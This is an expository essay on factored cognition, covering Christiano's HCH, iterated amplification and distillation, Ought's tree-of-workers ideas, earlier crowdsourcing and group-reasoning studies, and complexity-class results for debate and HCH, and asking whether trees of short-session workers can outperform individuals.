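# Factored cognition experiments: can trees of people working short sessions outperform any one person?

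## What a tree of short-session workers is, and what would count as superhuman

Factored cognition is the idea that hard intellectual problems can be solved through many small pieces of work, each done by someone who spends a few minutes on one question without knowing the whole problem. Ought, a non-profit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, ran most of the experiments on the idea between 2018 and 2020. Its *Factored Cognition* describes the approach as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". The workers in those early experiments were people. By 2022, when it published its *Factored Cognition Primer*, Ought was applying the same definition to programs that call language models.

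The interest in short sessions comes from machine learning. A model can learn to imitate people only from records of people at work. Researchers can record thousands of ten-minute sessions with different people and problems, but they can't do the same for ten years of work on one problem, most of which happens unrecorded in somebody's head. In *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, Ought rejects two obvious ways around this. A model trained on tasks paired with finished solutions gets no better than the solutions people can supply. A model trained on people's ratings learns to produce answers that seem good, but these may not be good answers when the question is hard. Ought instead proposes imitating the short efforts and combining them, which works only if they can add up to something that no single effort contains.

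### HCH

The idealised form of such a combination is older than Ought. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described it in January 2016 in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short post that he republished in 2018. A man called Hugh has a question-answering machine. When he puts a question to it, the machine returns exactly the answer that Hugh himself would give if he received that question and had the machine to consult. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, without end. Christiano named the process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If H(Q, M) stands for the person's answer to question Q with machine M at hand, the definition comes down to one equation:

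HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

Christiano thought this the best precise specification he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems. Readers quickly pointed out that HCH appears on both sides of the equation, so if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the copies form an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. More than one machine may also satisfy the equation, including bad ones. One commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule out bad solutions. The infinite tower is easier to prevent if Hugh answers what he can and otherwise asks only questions smaller than the one he received. The questions then eventually run out, and the copies of Hugh form a tree, with questions going down and answers coming back up.

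A tree staffed by real people has to be finite. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought gives each worker fifteen minutes and the whole tree a budget of n calls to workers. The worker at the top divides the budget among her subquestions, and the workers below her do the same with their shares.

### One question through three levels

Ought's example is the question "What is 351 × 5019?" Ought shows two levels, and the table adds a third by supposing that the worker who receives 300 × 5019 also wants help.

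| Worker | Question she sees | Subquestions she asks | Answers she gets | Answer she returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | What is 351 × 5019? | What is 300 × 5019? What is 50 × 5019? What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019? | 1505700; 250950; 1761669 | 1761669 |
| Middle | What is 300 × 5019? | What is 3 × 5019? | 15057 | 1505700 |
| Bottom | What is 3 × 5019? | None | None | 15057 |

Only the top worker sees the number 351. The middle worker cannot tell whether her product is part of a tax return or a physics problem, and she does not need to. A subquestion is self-contained if a worker can answer it, as she can, without knowing the larger problem it came from.

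Arithmetic is unusually easy to split into self-contained questions. In a 2019 talk on judging the answers of experts, Stuhlmüller used the example of whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. "Which factors are mentioned in the most recent clinical trial?" is self-contained, and a stranger could answer it in one session. But somebody must eventually decide, given how the options compare on all the factors. That question is self-contained only if its text includes the factors, the comparisons and the patient's preferences, and the worker still has to absorb all of this before her time runs out.

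### Amplification and distillation

Christiano uses "amplification" to mean making a question-answerer stronger by building a larger process that consults it many times. His example in *Capability amplification*, also from 2016, is a question-answerer that can't tell whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. But a person with twenty seconds can answer the question by asking it how to quantify solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concluding that sugar is about six times more soluble.

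Repeated amplification produces the tree. Start with a helper that always returns nothing. One round of amplification gives an unaided person, a second gives a person who can consult unaided people, and n rounds give a tree of n levels. Christiano argues that, under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point very similar to HCH. The expense grows fast, however. If every worker above the lowest level asks b subquestions, the tree needs

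1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹

workers. With a hundred subquestions each and three levels that makes 10,101 people, or roughly 2,500 hours at fifteen minutes a head, for one answer.

Distillation is meant to avoid running the whole tree for every question. After a round of amplification, engineers train a single fast model to reproduce the slow tree's answers, and in the next round the person consults that model. If the model faithfully copies an n-level tree, one person with access to it behaves like a tree of n + 1 levels. Faithful copying is a demanding condition, because an error that enters in one round becomes part of the helper in the next. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a summary of the whole cycle by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go. In AlphaGo Zero, a search many moves deep improves on the neural network's first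 guess at a move, and training then teaches the network to guess the result of the search directly.

The cycle also assumes the factored cognition hypothesis, which claims that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by recursively splitting them into small, self-contained subtasks. In the strongest version, Ought asks whether enough short, mostly context-free tasks, combined in the right way, could "solve any cognitive problem at arbitrarily high quality". Ought thought it reasonable to expect that they could not. If they could, a fifteen-minute worker and a simple procedure could match any institution or tool humanity might ever develop, and no task would really need the years of learning people put into it. Ought still kept the strong claim as a target because aiming at it might lead to methods that scale well in practice.

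### How trees differ from one another, and from relays

HCH is a family of systems, as a commenter under Christiano's post pointed out, with one member for each choice of person and time limit. Finite trees also differ in how many subquestions each worker may ask, how deep the tree goes, and how large the messages are, and a result about one tree may be weak evidence about another. Ought's imagined worker has a computer science degree, no other special knowledge, and fifteen minutes. Christiano's hopes for HCH apply only when the human is "suitably prudent and wise", and some of his examples allow a day. Some designs impose a bandwidth limit, which caps how much text a worker may read or write, and some allow pointers, which are references that let her pass on a whole book without reading it.

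In the comments on the HCH post, cousin_it proposed a tree with one day per person, ten subquestions each and ten levels, and asked what the hardest problem it could solve was. Christiano suggested something like going from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. By the calculation above, that tree would take about 1.1 billion working days, or about three million years. No experiment with human workers will come near that size, so experiments can test only small trees, and any conclusion about large ones is an extrapolation.

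A relay is a different arrangement, in which workers take turns on the same problem and the same notes. Ought writes a relay of three people as

H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where x is the problem, the number is how many calls remain, and the last item is the notes from the previous worker. The innermost worker goes first. Everyone in a relay sees the whole of x and must read both x and the notes within her session. If that takes twelve minutes of fifteen, she has three left in which to contribute. A worker low down in a tree escapes this burden, though only because someone above her has cut the problem up well. Mistakes also travel differently. A later relay worker can repair what an earlier one did, whereas in a simple tree a blunder at the top ruins the answer however good the work beneath it. A failed relay may therefore show only that people struggle to take over a half-finished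 problem from notes, which is weak evidence on whether the problem would have split into self-contained parts.

With real people, the two forms tend to mix because each session is timed. If the top worker's fifteen minutes keep running while she waits for answers, the entire tree has to finish within her session, but if the clock stops, she gains time to think and the limit no longer restricts her much. Ought preferred to stop the clock and, once an answer arrived, have a new worker take over her screen, using notes in place of what she remembered. Each point in such a tree is therefore a short relay of workers.

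### Four comparisons

To call a tree superhuman is to compare it with something, and the candidates differ enormously in difficulty.

The easiest comparison for a tree to win is with one of its own members working alone under the same time limit. Ought asks the reader to imagine having fifteen minutes and a hundred fast copies of themselves to delegate to. They could clearly do much more than in fifteen minutes alone, such as searching a long archive for a name. Winning this comparison would confirm that division of labour helps, which few people doubt.

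If the same member has ample time, the tree has to make up for everything she could learn. Christiano's hard case is writing a good textbook on general relativity with workers who last one day each and have never seen calculus. One person could study for years and then write it. In the tree, it may be impossible for any worker to come to understand relativity within the day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people who still write correct sentences about it. Christiano says this sounds like a hard problem. Richard Kennaway, commenting on the HCH post, doubted the value of success because it would only produce the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, faster. On that view, a tree can at best match its own member. But matching someone with unlimited time would still be remarkable, as no actual person has three million years.

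Outperforming the best human experts is a separate standard, because most people would not become leading mathematicians even with ample time. Cotra describes the scheme's aim as a system "ultimately much more capable than the best humans", and asking whether a tree can outperform any one person involves the same comparison. Experiments can easily mislead here because real workers know different things. A tree of a hundred may beat an individual only because one of the hundred happened to know the answer. Ought excludes this possibility in theory by assuming that all workers have the same background knowledge, but an experimenter who recruits real people can only approximate that condition.

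The hardest standard to meet is matching the best machine that anyone could train in some other way. Christiano applies a standard of this kind to HCHᴾ, a version of HCH that one could actually build. He defines it as a prediction algorithm P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P, but in Christiano's best case it is no less capable. He did not know whether to expect this, but guessed that HCHᴾ would probably fall short and that a variant that uses reinforcement learning to maximise the human's evaluation of its answers would probably succeed. Ought tried to state the standard exactly for a method f that makes n calls to workers: for every task x and every rival method g, some n exists such that f(x, n) solves x at least as well as g. It concluded that the question was not crisp, because people cannot reliably tell which of two solutions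 to a complex task is better, and because f or g might have solutions to some tasks built in. The standard still matters in practice, because developers have a strong reason to use other methods if trees lag behind them.

None of these comparisons counts total working time. Ought accepted very large numbers of calls because distillation would later reduce the work they required. In an experiment with human workers, people have to work all of those hours, so a tree that needs fifty hours to equal what one person does in two has matched her only on quality.

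They also don't settle whether a tree is safe. Christiano lists capability and alignment (here, whether the system still reflects the person's considered judgement) as separate hopes, with some tension between them: the more guarded Hugh is, the less his tree can do, but the more likely it is to reflect his interests. Cotra requires that distillation and amplification both preserve alignment, and that at least some human experts be able to reach arbitrarily high capability by delegating to assistants as intelligent as themselves. The performance of short-session trees bears on the last requirement. Ought isolates it by assuming that every worker is well motivated, so ill will among the workers can't explain a tree's failure.

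## What crowd work and group studies had shown before 2018

Earlier researchers who divided large jobs among strangers could not assume, as Ought could for its imagined trees, that every worker was well motivated. Most of these researchers hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post small jobs that anyone can take. In February 2010 the most common payment there was three cents, usually for a simple, independent task such as labelling a photograph. From about that year, several groups tried to get the same workforce to produce larger things, including edited prose, encyclopaedia articles and judgements about whole films.

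These studies are relevant to factored cognition, though none set out to test it, because they had real people do small pieces of larger tasks, often seeing only part of the whole. However, they compared their crowds with very different baselines, and seldom with one person who had the whole problem and plenty of time.

### Workflows that a designer lays out

In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) added buttons to Microsoft Word that let a writer select a paragraph and have Mechanical Turk workers shorten or proofread it. They estimated that about 30 per cent of the workers' responses to open-ended tasks were poor. One worker, given a paragraph full of mistakes, corrected a single character. Another, asked to reword a phrase, inserted ten synonyms in a row into the sentence.

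Their remedy was a three-stage process they called Find-Fix-Verify. To shorten a paragraph, ten workers mark phrases that could be trimmed, and the software keeps any phrase that at least a fifth of them marked. Five others rewrite each phrase. They can see the whole paragraph but edit only that phrase. Five more then vote out rewrites that damage the grammar or change the meaning. Finding and fixing are separate because a lazy worker who did both would pick the easiest mistake to fix.

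On five texts, the process cut paragraphs to between 78 and 90 per cent of their original length, with a median of just under two minutes' work across the three stages. Bernstein and colleagues tested proofreading on five other texts containing 49 errors. Workers caught 33 errors and fixed 29 of them, while Word's checker found 15. Since 28 of the 62 corrections that workers suggested were ungrammatical, this is decent evidence that unreliable people can be organised into a group that is more reliable than its members. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that workers are much better at checking than at writing. The shortening results support this less well, because voters removed 19 of 37 ungrammatical rewrites but also rejected 15 good ones.

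No worker in the study did the whole job alone, so the study doesn't show how the crowd compares with one member working alone, whether briefly or at length. It compared the crowd only with the grammar checker. That is a version of the fourth comparison, against machines, but the machine was very weak.

We can learn more about trees of people from the crowd's mistakes. In one technical sentence, two workers each shortened one of two parallel phrases. One removed the words in brackets and the other removed the main phrase, so the phrases no longer matched. Neither worker could have foreseen what the other would do. In another text, the author had written "GUI" (graphical user interface) instead of "GUIs", and the workers missed the error because they did not know what a GUI was. More workers with the same knowledge would presumably have missed it too.

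CrowdForge (2011), a system from Carnegie Mellon University, let workers do part of the planning. For an article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline. For each heading, several workers each supplied one fact, and another worker turned those facts into a paragraph. Software joined the paragraphs. The researchers produced five articles this way, which took an average of 36 small jobs and cost an average of $3.26 each. They also paid eight people $3.05 apiece to write the entire article alone. Fifteen new workers rated each article on a five-point scale for its facts, language and structure and for how much they liked it. The group articles averaged 4.01, the solo articles 3.75, and the corresponding Simple English Wikipedia entry 3.95.

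This result seems closer to the first comparison than to the second, in which one member has the whole problem and ample time, because the group beat individuals on roughly the same budget. The $3.05 payment gave solo writers little reason to spend an afternoon on the task, and their articles averaged 393 words, against 658 for the group's. The group's advantage was also only just significant (p = .05), with thirteen articles in all.

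Another CrowdForge experiment came closer to isolating the effect of combining work. Twenty workers each outlined an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Another twenty each received three of these outlines and built a new one using only their elements. In head-to-head choices, judges preferred the merged outline 61 per cent of the time. The best original outline won 74 per cent of its contests and the best merged one won 90 per cent. So a worker can improve on the best of her inputs just by recombining them, at least for outlines. This is again the first and easiest kind of comparison, with single workers who did the same short job. The New York articles had shown why outlines are worth improving, because each article had only one outline and a bad one spoiled everything that workers built on it.

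The group also made a chart comparing cars for a suburban family, which took 54 small jobs and cost $3.70. No single worker would make a similar chart, even for more than the whole group had earned. The crowd won by default, so the result is evidence about what people are willing to do for a few dollars, not about their ability.

The researchers' last task, which they thought might fail, was to turn a paper in *Science* about how social influence makes songs popular into a newspaper story. Two professional journalists helped to plan it, and the plan grew to 31 subtasks and 262 contributions from workers, for about $100. Finding the most important point in the whole paper proved too large a job for workers, but they did better with the abstract, which was already condensed. Four raters, including a journalist and the paper's first author, scored the opening sentences between 1.25 and 6.25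 out of 7. Descriptions of the research, which required each worker to read about an entire experiment, scored between 1.8 and 4.4. No worker mentioned the paper's finding that popularity was highly unpredictable, although the first author said that many reporters had missed it too. He judged the work slightly below what a high-quality newspaper would print. In this informal version of the third comparison, with experts, the best pieces fell just short of professional work and the worst fell far short.

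### Letting the workers split the task

CrowdForge's designers had to specify every stage, and the system did not support recursion. Turkomatic, which Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann presented in 2012, supported recursion by asking workers to divide a job into smaller jobs, which other workers could divide again or carry out. Its structure is the closest to a tree among the crowd systems from these years.

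The workers were partly successful when they planned by themselves. Quality rose substantially when the person who had commissioned the job watched the plan develop and stepped in to change it. Kulkarni and colleagues compared crowds with and without this supervision, so their result does not fall under any of the four comparisons with an outside rival. It is still somewhat discouraging for trees, because the person who steps in knows what the job is for and can see all of its parts, and nobody in a tree of short-session workers is in that position. If the work needs such a person to keep it on course, its parts were not self-contained.

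*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), by Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine, makes a related criticism of plans that designers fix in advance. The researchers followed 22 workers in six teams as each team built a web project using a set workflow. The workflow helped people coordinate, but in many cases it also stopped them from changing the plan when their work required it. Retelny and colleagues argue that all sufficiently complex work requires such changes, so the limit may be fundamental. These case studies had no solo worker as a baseline, and they test none of the four comparisons.

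It is debatable how far the argument applies to trees. Workers in a tree don't have to follow a plan fixed at the start, because each can read the answer to her first subquestion before choosing the second. This lets them adapt the questions they send down, but it is harder for them to report problems up the tree. Suppose a worker near the bottom gets a question that rests on a mistaken assumption made three levels above. She may notice that the question is odd, but she can't tell whether the oddity matters, because she doesn't know what the answer is for. At best she can mention it in her reply and hope that the worker above her passes it on.

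### Building an overall view out of partial ones

Some judgements, such as how important a scene is to a film, normally seem to require seeing the whole work. Verroios and Bernstein (2014), in *Context Trees*, looked for a way to get such judgements from people who had seen only a piece. Workers summarise small parts of the input, and others combine these summaries into summaries of larger parts, until a tree of summaries covers everything. Workers then consult the summaries when they judge their own piece.

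Verroios and Bernstein tried a tree of workers on a 4,000-word story and a 100-minute film. The workers' ratings of scenes were nearly as accurate as those of people who had taken in the whole story or film, and much more accurate than ratings produced by splitting it into independent segments. This is the cleanest version of the second comparison among the crowd experiments, because the people who took in the whole thing had enough time to absorb it.

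It also suggests a partial answer to the problem of questions that are not self-contained. If a worker needs context, other workers can write it down for her in a form short enough to read. This works only if their summaries keep what she needs. A summary probably preserves the importance of a scene to a plot. It may lose a detail that only becomes significant in the last chapter, such as an alibi in a detective story, because whoever summarises chapter two has no reason to keep it. A long mathematical argument would be even harder to summarise, since dropping one condition can ruin it. Verroios and Bernstein also had a crowd solve a puzzle of 462,000 interlocking pieces, which is impressive for its size. But the puzzle was itself hierarchical, so the workers did not have to discover how to divide an unfamiliar problem.

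Two years later, Hahn, Chang, Kim and Kittur applied a similar idea to research on the web. Their Knowledge Accelerator combined small contributions into answers to practical questions, without relying on any one person to keep the whole answer in mind. One question listed in Carnegie Mellon University's (2016) announcement was how to unclog a bathroom drain. The finished answers compared well with the top information sources on the web, and their quality ratings approached or exceeded those of carefully edited, reputable sources.

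That is roughly the third comparison, if a reputable website counts as expert work, but it is a lenient version. The crowd was collecting and arranging knowledge that other people had already worked out and published, and a good answer about a blocked drain doesn't require anyone to understand something that takes months to learn. Christiano's relativity textbook is difficult because relativity does take months to learn.

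### The price of splitting

In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) studied what people gain and lose when a large task is split into many small ones. Their motivating example was someone who would struggle to rank a big collection of photographs but can easily compare two at a time in spare moments. They compared arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks done whole with the same tasks done in pieces.

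*Break It Down* reports that doing the tasks in pieces took longer overall than doing them whole, but produced higher-quality work and a better experience for the workers, one that may hold up better under interruptions. The higher quality counts in favour of splitting under the second comparison. But these tasks were especially well suited to splitting, because it is obvious how to divide a recording or a long sum, and the pieces hardly depend on each other. It seems reasonable to expect splitting to add even more time where workers must first figure out where to cut and then explain each piece to a stranger.

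### Groups that talk to each other

Psychologists had found small groups that outperformed their best member, or at least the best of an equal number of people working separately. The clearest case is *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), a study led by Patrick Laughlin. The solver tries to crack a hidden code, in which ten letters stand for ten numbers, in as few trials as possible. On each trial, the solver proposes a sum in letters, such as A + D, and learns the answer in letters. If A is 3, D is 5 and G is 8, the answer is G. The solver then guesses part of the code and learns whether the guess is right.

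Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals, and they proposed more complex equations. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three beat the best individuals on similar puzzles. These studies test the third comparison on a small scale, since each group is compared with only the best of a handful of participants, who need not have been experts. They also count trials rather than minutes, and five people discussing one equation may put in far more thought per trial than one person does.

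The advantage doesn't appear on every task. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* compared how well four-person groups and sets of four people working separately could work out a hidden rule from evidence. The groups were as good as the best of the four individuals at avoiding implausible hypotheses, but only as good as the second best at finding correct ones.

Even the favourable results transfer poorly to trees. Every member of Laughlin's groups saw the whole problem and the full history of trials, and could interrupt as soon as someone made a mistake. ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems* quotes Laughlin crediting the groups' success to people's ability to work together to adopt correct responses and reject wrong ones. A group member can reject a wrong hypothesis about the letter G because she remembers what happened two trials ago,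 but a worker in a tree has only her own question and the answers to her subquestions. If groups succeed because they share context, trees lack what made them succeed. The case for trees also depends on gains that continue into the thousands of workers, whereas groups of three did better than pairs but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

### How factored cognition differs from crowdsourcing

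Factored cognition uses small paid tasks, as crowd work does, but by design it gives each worker little context. Crowdsourcing designers want a usable product at a low price and have no reason to hide the larger job from workers. Soylent's editors saw the full paragraph around the phrase they were fixing, and CrowdForge's fact-finders could tell they were contributing to an article on New York.

The other change is that the workers split the task themselves, and do so recursively. Most of the crowd systems relied on someone outside the crowd, a researcher who understood the task, to decide on the stages. Turkomatic had workers do the splitting, but it worked best when an informed outsider stepped in.

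A designer can also repair a workflow that fails. When CrowdForge's workers could not handle a whole scientific paper, the researchers gave them the abstract instead. They could make this repair because they had read the paper and knew what a good news story looks like. In a tree meant to answer questions beyond any one person, nobody outside the tree understands the problem well enough to do this, so the workers have to find the right way to divide the problem themselves.

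## The theoretical case for trees of human workers, 2016–2018

In talks to AI safety researchers in April and May 2018, Stuhlmüller described how the members of a tree might organise work on a problem without an outside designer. Each worker gets a workspace, a screen showing one question and the budget for it. She can open documents that came with the question, ask subquestions or return an answer. Each subquestion gets a share of her budget and opens a workspace for another worker.

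If the workspaces are isolated and a new person takes each one for about fifteen minutes, nobody can build up a private understanding of the problem over weeks, so whatever one step contributes to the next has to be in writing. Stuhlmüller wanted AI systems to learn from these written records, because a bad result could then come only from a series of steps that people had endorsed. He thought this was far from guaranteeing good results, but a much better starting point than training a system on results alone.

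### Pointers and short messages

Some questions and answers are too long to fit in one message. For example, a worker can't ask a colleague why the protagonist of a novel crashed his car if the question has to contain the whole novel. Stuhlmüller's solution was the pointer, a reference to another message that the recipient can open, ignore or pass on unopened. A pointer to a novel might open into pointers to its two halves, and each half can be divided the same way. Eight rounds of halving split a 300-page book into 256 pieces of just over a page, and a different worker can search each piece for the crash. Finding out why the crash happened may be harder, because if the reason is a quarrel two hundred pages earlier, someone has to think of asking about quarrels.

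In most of Stuhlmüller's examples, the questions and answers that workers read directly were only a sentence or two long, although he could have let workers write pages. He said that keeping them short makes the work easier to automate and reduces one class of security vulnerabilities. He presumably had in mind messages that manipulate whoever reads them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) make a similar point about AI systems that argue in front of a human judge. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to talk a person into something dangerous, so an attacker would need many of them.

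Short messages, however, leave little room for background, and a worker without it may misread the question. Stuhlmüller expected the right limit to be at least slightly looser than in his examples, and wanted experiments with people to inform the choice. Ought later built a cap on incoming and outgoing text into its software, and suggested 400 characters per workspace, or about seventy words.

Stuhlmüller also wanted the workers to rely less on what they already knew. Any English speaker can tell at a glance whether two English sentences contradict each other, but knowing English doesn't help with a language that no worker speaks. To handle such a language, a tree would have to work out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, trying every way of pairing up phrases. He admitted that this would take an impractical number of workers, and that finding the right way to split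 the task was substantially harder than the task itself.

Stuhlmüller suggested using the tree itself to find the right split. A worker can first ask "What approach should we take to problem #1?", where #1 is a pointer to the problem. She receives the answer as another pointer, #2, and asks someone to apply approach #2 to problem #1. She can also ask how people should choose an approach. As more of the budget goes to such questions, the method can move further from anything she would have tried herself. Stuhlmüller called this in some ways the most important of his examples, because he did not expect very good solutions from workers who just picked a split that looked sensible to them.

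### Running any program by asking questions

With pointers and short sessions, much of a tree's work comes to resemble programming. A worker may have nothing to do except pass an instruction on to whoever handles each item in a list, without knowing what the list is about. Stuhlmüller pointed out that trees of this kind are computationally universal, meaning that they can carry out any procedure that a computer can. One way to show this is to have the workers act as an interpreter for a programming language. Each of them then needs only to see which rule of the language applies and to apply it. (Ascription universality, which Christiano defined later, is a different and more demanding property.)

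Ought turned the argument into a demonstration towards the end of 2018. Its engineer Derek Elkins had written Affable, a program for recursive question-answering that stores what its human user does and reuses it when the same kind of question comes up again. Elkins tried it on the lambda calculus, a minimal notation in which people can write any computer program as functions applied to other functions. In this notation, λx.x is the function that returns whatever it receives. He asked what two expressions evaluate to:

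(λx.x)(λy.y)

(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z)

The first expression applies a function that returns its input unchanged to a copy of itself, so the answer is λy.y. In the second, λx.λy.x takes two inputs and returns the first, so the answer is λw.w. Elkins reached these answers through the subquestions of the CEK machine, a standard procedure that evaluates an expression in very small steps, such as finding the function, finding its input, and looking up what a variable currently stands for. The second expression probably mattered because looking up x requires skipping past y, and the first expression has no such step.

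After those two questions, Ought reports, Affable could evaluate every other expression in the lambda calculus without human help, including exponentiation and programs that loop forever. Elkins confirmed this by reading the stored steps as code. A very small amount of human work can therefore be enough to run any program. But Elkins already knew the CEK machine and only had to enter its rules. A user who had never heard of it would have had to invent it, or something like it. Stuhlmüller had made the same distinction in his talk, saying that if a tree can't solve some problem, it is because people working in short sessions can't come up with the right program, not because the tree can't run it.

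### A formula with thirty variables

Given the right program, a tree can do things that none of its members could do. One example is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is correct. Such a formula is a statement about true-or-false variables, each introduced by "for every" or "there is". The statement "For every x there is a y such that exactly one of them is true" is correct, because y can always be the opposite of x. Reversing the order to "There is a y such that, for every x, exactly one of them is true" makes it incorrect, because no single y is the opposite of both values of x.

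Workers can evaluate the first statement with a simple rule. The top worker asks two subquestions, one with x fixed as true and one with x fixed as false. The workers who receive these each ask two more, with y fixed as well, and the workers who receive those can answer directly. A worker whose formula begins with "for every" returns "true" only if both answers she receives are "true". If it begins with "there is", one "true" is enough.

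The rule is the same for thirty variables. Each worker fixes one variable and asks two subquestions, so the tree has 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 workers on its lowest level and about twice as many in total. If checking one case takes a minute, one person checking every case without sleep would need more than 2,000 years. If the workers on each level act at the same time and every step takes a minute, the tree needs 61 minutes: thirty to send the questions down, one to check the cases, and thirty to pass the answers back up. Every question is self-contained as long as the formula is short enough to copy out.

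A tree can therefore outperform one of its members working for a whole lifetime on a task that clearly involves reasoning. But an ordinary laptop could check the same billion cases within minutes, so the example doesn't show that the tree outperforms computers.

It also depends on workers who hardly ever make mistakes. Suppose all thirty variables come with "there is" and the formula is false in every case. A single worker on the lowest level who wrongly answers "true" then makes the whole tree answer "true". If one worker in a million makes this mistake, there will be about 1,070 errors. Giving each case to three people and taking the majority answer would reduce the expected number to about 0.003, but only if their mistakes are independent, which they aren't if all three misunderstand a symbol in the same way.

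Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, trained models on a task with almost the same structure. The task was to sum a function's values over all strings of six zeros and ones that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*. Replacing the first star with 0 and then with 1 gives two smaller questions, whose answers are added together. The models learned this task and four others almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program, not a person, split the questions, and Christiano and colleagues accept that the experiments therefore don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

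### What the complexity results assume

Complexity theory offers a more general way to describe what a tree could do if its workers had the right method. It classifies problems by how the steps or memory needed to solve them grow with the length of the question, n. A problem is in P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial such as n³. It is in PSPACE if the memory needed grows no faster than a polynomial, however long the computation takes. EXP allows the number of steps to grow exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. PSPACE contains all of P, and EXP contains all of PSPACE. Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is a standard PSPACE problem, since one can rewrite any other problem in the class as such a formula.

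Irving and colleagues used this fact to analyse debate, their proposal that two AI systems argue over an answer and a human picks the winner. They replaced the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, and proved that debate can then settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. In the thirty-variable case, one debater chooses values for the "there is" variables and the other for the "for every" variables. After thirty moves, the judge has to check only one case, instead of the billion that the tree had to check. Irving and colleagues also observed that amplification matches another definition of PSPACE, as recursion to polynomial depth, so they expected debate and amplification to have similar capabilities, at least in theory.

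In debate, this work falls to the debaters instead of the judge, and they must choose well without seeing every case. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the original framework assumed an honest debater able to simulate exponentially many steps, and they design protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number. In a tree of people, the workers have to do all of the exponential work themselves.

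In July 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger applied the same kind of analysis to HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He proved that HCH without pointers can solve everything in PSPACE, and that with pointers it can solve every yes-or-no problem for which some program always finishes with the right answer. Pointers help because they let a person work on one small part of an enormous record and pass on the rest unread. Both results are lower bounds, and Hubinger soon improved the first in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, where "weak" means without pointers.

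Hubinger's proof shows how people can follow a computation that is too large for any of them to write down. The top worker asks what state the machine was in at its last step. The worker who gets that question asks about the state and a few memory cells at the step before, and so on back to the start, so no message contains the machine's whole memory. The messages stay short even for long computations, because it takes only ten digits to refer to step 1,073,741,824. But the questions go back through every step, so a computation of that length would need a tree more than a billion workers deep. At fifteen minutes per worker, it would take about 30,000 years, even with unlimited workers. Hubinger's improvement thus depends on trees of exponential depth, whereas polynomial depth is enough for PSPACE.

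The results also rest on strong assumptions. Hubinger assumes that the person can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing beyond it, and that the model has learned its task perfectly. One commenter called the first assumption "pretty wrong", since he could solve small cases of problems thought to lie outside P but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, but a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. Irving and colleagues say that their arguments from complexity classes "are analogies only".

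A bigger problem for trees of people is that both proofs supply the method. Irving and colleagues begin theirs by choosing a judge to suit the problem, and Hubinger writes out the strategy his human follows. This is a reasonable way to find out how much a scheme could do in principle, but it doesn't show whether people who don't know the method could discover it in short sessions.

### Whether short sessions can find the method

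Christiano and colleagues thought many real tasks would split into smaller ones, and their main example was choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. One copy of the AI system could compare how useful the designs are, another could compare their costs, and others could search for risks. Each of these questions splits into narrower ones about details such as particular routes, groups of passengers, construction costs and interest rates. A person then weighs the answers, with help from more copies if she wants it.

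They also argued that splitting a task among copies needn't be efficient, as long as it improves on one copy working alone. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one, a model can learn from the improved answers, and the next round starts from a higher level. Copies have no office politics, and they can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel. Human organisations lack these advantages and still often outperform individuals.

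But a gain in one round doesn't guarantee a gain in the next, and the process stops when further splitting no longer helps. The comparison with organisations is also weaker than it first appears, because people in an engineering firm have each spent years learning their part of the work, while workers in the tree have at most fifteen minutes to learn anything.

Stuhlmüller chose a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook to show how serious this is. A reader who gets that far has solved many easier problems and picked up concepts and rules of thumb. The workers can open the book through a pointer, but none has time to read the first half. They must somehow replace what the reader learned with something written down.

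Stuhlmüller said he wasn't entirely sure how to do this. He thought workers could start by translating the relevant parts of the book into explicit descriptions of what each statement means, built out of pointers to the meanings of its terms. Later workers could then ask whether a statement with one meaning implies a statement with another. He acknowledged that this resembled the AI research of earlier decades, which tried to write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules and, in his view, failed. He hoped to do better mainly because his method could use exponentially large computations, since distillation meant that nobody would ever run them in full.

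Checking a mathematical argument in small pieces is more plausible. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows basic mathematics but no category theory. If she is told that free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, she can accept that the free functor is unique without knowing what any of these terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether people are good at reasoning this way. Even if they are, someone first had to work out which three facts to combine.

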